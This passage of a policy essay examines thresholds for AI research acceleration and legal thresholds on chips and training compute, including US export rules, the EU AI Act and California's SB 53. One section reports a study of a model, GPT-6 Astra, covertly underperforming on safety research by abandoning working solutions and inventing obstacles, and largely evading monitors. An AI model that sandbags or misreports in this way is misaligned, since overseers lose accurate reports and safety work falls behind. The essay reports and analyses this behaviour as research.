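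The public data allow milder readings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the acceleration but notes that the data from public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Only the data from unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A jump from moving to a larger class of model would not repeat every year, whereas Anthropic's threshold is meant for self-reinforcing acceleration.

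The timing may also partly reflect Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, whose scores on the public index began rising faster well before Anthropic's did. METR's finding that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025 is consistent with this, though METR believes AI has since become the main cause.

All these ratios also depend on the assumption that a point on the index represents the same amount of ability at every score. If a point at today's scores represented a fifth less ability than a point at 2024 scores, an apparent acceleration of 1.9 would really be about 1.5. An error of that size could decide whether a company meets a threshold on the rate of progress.

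On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met it, according to the model's system card from one day earlier, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both can be true because the filing relies on models Anthropic expects to build. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

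### How much work AI must take over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* figures, also from November, measure success on tasks instead. Its agents' success rates were 46% on research tasks of two to four hours (up from 23% in March), 79% on checks of training runs and 25% on code that serves models. These success rates don't measure the rate of progress, but simple arithmetic connects the two.

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI does a share f of the work ten times faster while the rest stays the same. The project then takes (1 − f) + f/10 = 1 − 0.9f, so the overall speed is

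1 / (1 − 0.9f)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI speeds up tenfold | Overall speed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 56% | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times |

As AI gets faster, the work it cannot do soon takes up most of the total time. If AI does half the work ten times faster, the overall speed rises 1.8 times. Making AI a hundred times faster raises that only to 1.98, whereas keeping it at ten times and extending it to another tenth of the work raises it to 2.2.

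Suppose, for illustration, that a research team splits its time equally among OpenAI's three kinds of task, and that each success rate is the share of the time that AI can take over. The average is 50%, so the team works 1.8 times as fast. If the team spent half its time on code that serves models and a quarter on each of the others, the figure would be 1.65. If it spent half on watching training runs, the figure would be 2.06. Whether OpenAI's agents double this team's speed therefore depends on how the team divides its time. An outcome threshold was supposed to avoid the need to weight tasks, but predicting the outcome from test scores still requires those weights.

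This estimate is also too generous, because people have to check the agents' work and redo the failures. In GDPval, reviewing an attempt took about 27% of the time a professional needed for the task. With another 10% for the AI's attempt and 50% for redoing failures, the work takes 87% of the old time, and the speed-up falls from 1.8 times to 1.15 times.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

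Doubling the speed of researchers is much less than doubling progress, so Anthropic's clarification of April 2026 matters. In its example, computing and efficiency each grow threefold a year, for combined growth of ninefold, and doubling that rate means 81-fold growth in a year. If AI doesn't make computing grow faster, computing still contributes a factor of 3, and efficiency must supply the other 27, which is three ordinary years of efficiency improvement in one.

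Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI does not speed up the supply of chips. Cotra uses a common economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power for experiments, tripling output takes nine times the labour. She estimates that doubling progress takes four to nine times the effective labour at first, and perhaps ten times by now, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

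Under the formula, a fourfold gain in labour requires AI to speed up 83% of the work tenfold. A ninefold gain requires 99%, and a tenfold gain requires all of it. AI could therefore meet a threshold of "twice as productive" by speeding up 56% of the work tenfold, but "twice the progress" might require it to speed up nearly all of the work.

Cotra finds support in informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly 12-fold gain. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, and OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. AI that limited seems unlikely to be speeding up 99% of the work. Either much of the acceleration has other causes, or Cotra's model overstates how much of the work AI must speed up, or researchers are working around the bottlenecks.

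### If one task can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but researchers can change the mix. If a team's AI is excellent at running small experiments but poor at writing code to serve models, the team can run many more experiments and postpone ideas that need new serving code.

Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which is zero when the proportions are fixed and grows as tasks become easier to swap. If researchers divide their time optimally, the overall speed is a power mean of the speeds on each task, whose exponent is the elasticity minus one. The table again assumes that AI is ten times faster at its share of the original work.

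| Elasticity | Overall speed if AI's share is half | Share needed to double the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.8 times | 56% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 30% |
| 2 | 5.5 times | 11% |
| Unlimited | 10 times | any |

If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and coding takes a third of researchers' time, eight times as much code yields twice the research, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Arguments like Kwa's depend on such assumptions, and there is little evidence on the true elasticity in AI research. It is probably low for some steps, because no number of literature summaries can replace the result of an unfinished training run. How much a very uneven system speeds up research depends more on this elasticity than on a few more points on any benchmark.

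The main advantage of an outcome threshold is that nobody has to estimate the elasticity, the weights or the effort of checking, because the pace of progress already reflects them all. A weakness in serving code affects the slope of the index only if it holds research back, in which case the slope stays flat even if the other scores are high.

### Late confirmation and a missing comparison

The disadvantage is delay, because researchers need several models to see a change in slope. By the time a doubled rate has lasted a year, the company has made two years of progress at the old rate. After a year of data, METR's interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that required the whole interval to lie above 2 would not have triggered, while a "cannot rule out" rule, like the one Anthropic used for biology, would have. Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording reduces the delay by allowing a forecast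 to count, but outsiders then have to trust the forecast.

Estimates can also change quickly as models are added. Mowshowitz traces Anthropic's estimate from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, to about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model and 1.9 with METR's internal data. Part of the increase comes from new information about the same period, so the pace of research may not have changed as fast as the estimates.

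Attributing a measured doubling of progress to AI requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without it. The obvious method is a trial in which people do some work with AI and some without, but such trials are becoming less reliable. METR (2026) found that software developers became less likely to finish tasks when it assigned them to work without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. Others struggled to report their hours because they did unrelated work while an AI agent ran. METR concluded that the trial's central estimate was probably a bad guide to the real effect. A company would also struggle to run such a trial on itself, because it would have to keep some of its research staff from using AI for months.

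The choice of safeguards depends on what doubled the pace of progress. Hiring would leave the company with a management problem and some extra urgency, but if AI was the cause, the next model could speed up work on the one after. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted details of its bottleneck analysis.

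### Moving the baseline, the question or the staff

The acceleration ratio can stay low because the baseline is high. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's index now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies a baseline of about 15 points a year. A company that instead chose an unusually good period, when the index rose by 18 points a year, would report an acceleration of 1.6. If it later moved the baseline to include 2026, the ratio would fall towards 1 even as progress continued at the new speed. Anthropic's rule limits this by excluding periods with significant AI contributions, but someone must decide when those periods began. METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when some staff were already using AI heavily, so using it may understate the acceleration compared with progress without AI.

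A company can get the survey answer it wants by asking about value instead of speed, or about full replacement instead of partial help. It can also choose whom to ask, since power users will report larger gains than average staff, and researchers whose work AI handles badly will report smaller ones.

A company that hires heavily while its AI improves could also attribute its faster progress to the added staff. The 2025 wording had a similar but less obvious problem. As AI takes over junior researchers' routine work, the company gives them other tasks, so their job comes to consist of whatever AI cannot yet do. AI may then be unable to "fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher" for years, even as the company needs fewer junior researchers. Defining the job as it was in a stated year would prevent this.

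Developers can also change a threshold's wording. Mowshowitz thinks that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He would like companies to honour the original wording even when it looks mistaken, because commitments are meant to be binding when the time comes. Anthropic's July revision took effect one week before the date its August report covers. Most of the changes have sensible explanations, and Anthropic did declare the new threshold met four months later, when it was about to sell shares to the public. Still, a regulator would want to judge each model by the wording in force when its developer trained it, and also publish the result under the new wording.

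### Covertly worse work on safety research

Companies control baselines and surveys, but OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a distortion that came from the model. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research, without disclosing it. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks and changed only their stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when they were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

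The drop was associated with ethical doubts that the model expressed. OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly failed to detect the behaviour.

An evaluator who saw only the lower score would have underestimated Astra's ability at these tasks by more than a third. Tests for a research threshold are safety work, and a model may recognise them as such. Evaluators can guard against this by describing the same task in several ways and counting the best result, much as they try several prompts when eliciting a dangerous skill and count the best result.

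An outcome threshold is less exposed to misleading test scores, since a model that works at full strength on capabilities research will speed up progress whatever it scores on a test. But the slope of a capability index would not show that safety research was falling behind. If AI contributed only 10/16 as much to safety work as to capabilities work, a developer that assumed equal help for both would be too optimistic about how soon its safeguards could catch up.

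## Legal thresholds on chips and training compute

Lawmakers can avoid comparing AI with people by regulating what goes into a system. They mostly regulate the chips a developer buys and its training compute, which is the number of calculations used to train a model. Both can be measured in ordinary units with a true zero, without choosing a group of people as a reference. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since 2022, and the history of those restrictions shows how a company can design a product to get around a threshold with several parts.

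### Two bars joined by "and"

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began to require licences for sending the most advanced AI chips to China. It said it would deny most applications by default. The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more *and* had a processing performance of at least 4,800 (BIS, 2022). Processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 600 trillion 8-bit ones.

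The threshold for data transfer speed made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A fast chip with slow connections is therefore less useful for training.

Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a processing performance of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia introduced the A800 for China. It had the same processing performance but a transfer rate of 400, so the rule did not cover it. Nvidia then made the same change to its next chip, the H100. The resulting H800 had a processing performance of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but could still be exported freely because its transfer rate was low enough.

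BIS had anticipated that a chip might be slowed by a software limit that the customer could remove, so the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate. Testing a model with good elicitation similarly measures what the model can be made to do. But the rule's wording did not cover a chip that really was slower in that one respect.

In the same document, BIS also set a disjunctive rule for less advanced chips. A chip came under the anti-terrorism controls that apply to countries such as Iran and North Korea if it met either of two thresholds, 8 trillion operations a second or 150 gigabytes a second, both of which the A800 far exceeded.

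### The 2023 rewrite and the H20

A year later, BIS (2023) replaced the old definition with two simpler tiers. It dropped the transfer threshold and added one for performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density threshold, a company could sell several small chips, each below the processing threshold, for a customer to use together. Export Compliance Daily gives the new figures and reports that BIS made the change because chips below the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training.

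| Rule | Chips covered | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Transfer rate of at least 600 *and* processing of at least 4,800 | no | no |
| October 2023, upper tier | Processing of at least 4,800, *or* processing of at least 1,600 *and* density of at least 5.92 | yes | no |
| October 2023, lower tier | Processing from 2,400 to 4,800 *and* density from 1.6 to 5.92, *or* processing of at least 1,600 *and* density from 3.2 to 5.92 | in upper tier | no |

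The A800 and H800 were now covered on processing performance alone. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a density of about 2.9 and a processing performance of 2,368, just over 1% below the 2,400 threshold. A chip falls in the lower tier if it meets both conditions in either of two pairs, and the H20 fails one condition in each pair.

Since BIS no longer limited the transfer rate, Nvidia raised it to 900 gigabytes a second in the H20, the same as the unrestricted H100 and more than twice the A800's. The H20's memory is also faster than the H100's, at 4 terabytes a second compared with about 3.4. Memory speed often matters more than processing speed when a company runs a finished model for its users.

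In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. In July, it said it would grant such licences. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider applications for China case by case if a chip had a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A chip had to be below both limits to qualify, so designers could no longer choose to meet only one.

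### The cheapest bar to miss

Suppose a company could get a product below one threshold for $10 million and below another for $1 billion. If a rule covers only products that meet both thresholds, the company can escape it for $10 million. If meeting either threshold is enough, escaping costs $1.01 billion. When a rule requires a product to meet every threshold, the cost of escaping is therefore the cost of getting below the cheapest one, however high the product scores on the others. Adding a third threshold to such a rule can never make escaping more expensive, and may make it cheaper.

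The redesigned chips were weaker, as the 2022 rule intended, but the loss was modest. Suppose chips spend 20% of their time waiting for data from one another. Cutting the transfer rate from 600 to 400 makes the waiting take 1.5 times as long, so the whole job takes 10% longer. A buyer could make up most of the difference with 10% more chips.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, one of the best openly available models when it was released in December 2024. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to handle communication, and some of those would have been needed even with faster connections.

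The reply is stronger for the H20. It has only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, which is a serious loss for training large models but a smaller one for running them. The 2023 rule was measurably better than the 2022 rule because Nvidia gave up about 85% of the H100's processing performance to escape it, compared with a third of the A100's transfer rate to escape the earlier rule. Regulators could judge any draft threshold by how much of the dangerous ability a product must lose before the rule stops applying.

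### Counting all the chips a customer can use

Restrictions on shipping chips also left customers free to rent them abroad. According to BIS (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Computing is significant when the total processing performance exceeds 12,000,000, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s.

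The unit is still processing performance, but the rule now adds it up over all the chips. A customer therefore gains little by choosing slightly slower chips, since slightly more of them reach the same total. This applies only to chips advanced enough for BIS to control. At 16 bits per operation, the limit of 12,000,000 is 750,000 trillion operations a second. At a typical training efficiency of 40%, a customer at the limit could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year.

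The total covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work so that they operate as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might add them together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. A customer could try to stay under the limit at each of several unlinked sites. Splitting the chips this way would make training one large model awkward, since the chips have to exchange results, but would hardly affect running many copies of a finished model.

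BIS also extended its licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. When a factory makes an advanced chip for a designer that the US has not approved, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in the upper tier, and it has now narrowed the ways to show otherwise. Like Anthropic's "cannot rule out" standard for biology, this presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the exemption.

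### The EU AI Act: a comparison with the best models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold above which a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model meets the threshold if it has *high-impact capabilities*, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

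The reference group is therefore other AI systems, but their abilities are uneven too. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each lead on different abilities. A rule that required a model to match the best recorded result on every ability might exclude both, while a rule that required matching only one might include a model that excelled only at chess problems. The standard also rises as the best models improve, so a model could leave the class without becoming any less dangerous.

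The Act makes this less of a problem by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks.

The Commission can also put a model below 10²⁵ in the class, by considering seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

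- the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model);
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
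- the number of registered end users.

Annex XIII doesn't assign weights to these criteria or specify how many a model must meet. This makes the rule hard to design around, because a developer can't tell which criteria a model would have to fail. But two officials could also reach opposite conclusions about the same profile without either misreading the Act.

### California's line at 10²⁶

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a simpler test. According to the National Law Review, it regulates "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

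A developer counts as large only if it meets both the compute and the revenue thresholds. To address opponents' concerns, legislators narrowed earlier drafts by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covered.

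A compute line has a real advantage over every test of ability in that a developer can work out the answer before training starts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and far below the Californian one. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the calculation counts only those. It doesn't require anyone to choose benchmarks, hire experts or judge whether the model is hiding what it can do.

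The disadvantage of a fixed compute threshold is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example for its research threshold, then in about two years 10²⁵ operations will be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. Models below the threshold therefore become more capable over time.

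Soon after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the law's compute threshold, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By the formula above, training DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a third of the European threshold and 3% of the Californian one.

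### Most of the year's Claude models

More efficient training has now also brought leading American models below the threshold. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

SB 53's compute threshold covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore can't leave out later training or restart the count by releasing an updated model under a new name. Anthropic appears to have counted in a similar way. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that a later clarification on Twitter confirmed that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Most of the 2026 models therefore seem to fall below California's threshold.

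Anthropic has not published a list of which of its models exceed 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below that line, and that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, are above it. His new guess for the Opus 4 models is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter, or 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If reinforcement learning and other later training added another 37%, the total would pass 10²⁶, so it matters whether that training is counted.

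If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic is still a frontier developer with duties under the law. But it would not need a transparency report for an Opus model below the threshold, even if that model was better than every model that existed a year earlier. A company that kept all its models below the threshold would have no duties under the law.

In Europe, models just below 10²⁶ are still well above the 10²⁵ presumption. Some models could be much smaller, since Kaplan describes many as using considerably less than 10²⁶, but the Commission could still cover those based on their capabilities. A model can fall into the European class through its capabilities, its compute or a decision by the Commission, so training efficiently is much less useful to a developer trying to escape the rules.

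The two laws may also differ on computing done outside the training run. A developer can have a large model write training text for a smaller one, which is a form of distillation. The AI Act's preamble counts the computing used to generate this synthetic data, while SB 53's definition does not mention it. Neither text clearly counts the computing that trained the large model, so a small model could gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the large one's official computing total.

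Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models were trained with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would have put them over California's threshold. Someone who can see a company's records can easily check its training compute, but outsiders' estimates can be wrong by enough to place a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

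backslashN thinks Kaplan's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because a developer might train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to be monitored. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods are three times as efficient, a model of that level would still need 10²⁶. But his figures imply that one more improvement in efficiency would put such a model below the threshold.

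### What could replace the line

California's Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on whether to keep the state's definition by 1 January 2027, and new ones every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department lists what the law tells it to consider: where possible, developers should be able to find out before training whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and people outside the company should be able to verify the result.

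Those aims favour inputs over abilities, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. But in 2025, a group of experts advising California proposed giving ability a larger role. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, their report found fixed thresholds both too narrow and too broad, and recommended considering a model's capabilities, the access it gives users, where companies deploy it and how it behaves under attack. A small model that helped design malware would receive scrutiny, while a large one that a company used only for business analytics might not. This approach matches scrutiny to danger better, but it would again give developers a reason to test their models badly. The analytics example also assumes that nobody will use the model for anything else, but a large general model could do much more if someone stole it or its owner changed plans.

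*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Efficiency gains do not make this definition outdated, because it is relative to the current state of the art. But it has the same weaknesses as the EU's comparison with the most advanced models.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) for regulating companies instead of models, using a trigger such as total spending on AI research and development. Total spending is harder to shrink than a single training run. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes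 about 70 million hours on an H100 at 40% efficiency. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent in the quarter. A company can therefore keep each model under a compute threshold while its total spending grows fourfold a year. A spending test would miss a small developer that copies a leading model cheaply. A revenue test would miss that developer too, along with well-funded companies that give their models away.

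How lawmakers combine the criteria matters at least as much as which ones they choose. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million in computing. In the example above, the same model would have fallen outside the law if the price of an H100 had dropped from $2 to $1.40 an hour. The bill also covered models distilled from covered ones, with a cost threshold of only $5 million. If California required models to meet both its compute threshold and a capability test, its law would cover fewer models than it does now. If meeting either one were enough, the law would also cover the efficient models that the compute threshold misses. Lawmakers could still use compute to determine, before training, which developers have to prepare for testing.

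In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for California that reach beyond the largest training runs. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successor without human input, a test based on what a system does rather than how much computing went into it. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) lists support from the Secure AI Project, AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, and LawAI's policy director Charlie Bullock, who singled out the limits on self-improving AI. They endorsed the package as a whole, not a particular replacement for the 10²⁶ line. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie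 Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the law for years. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.
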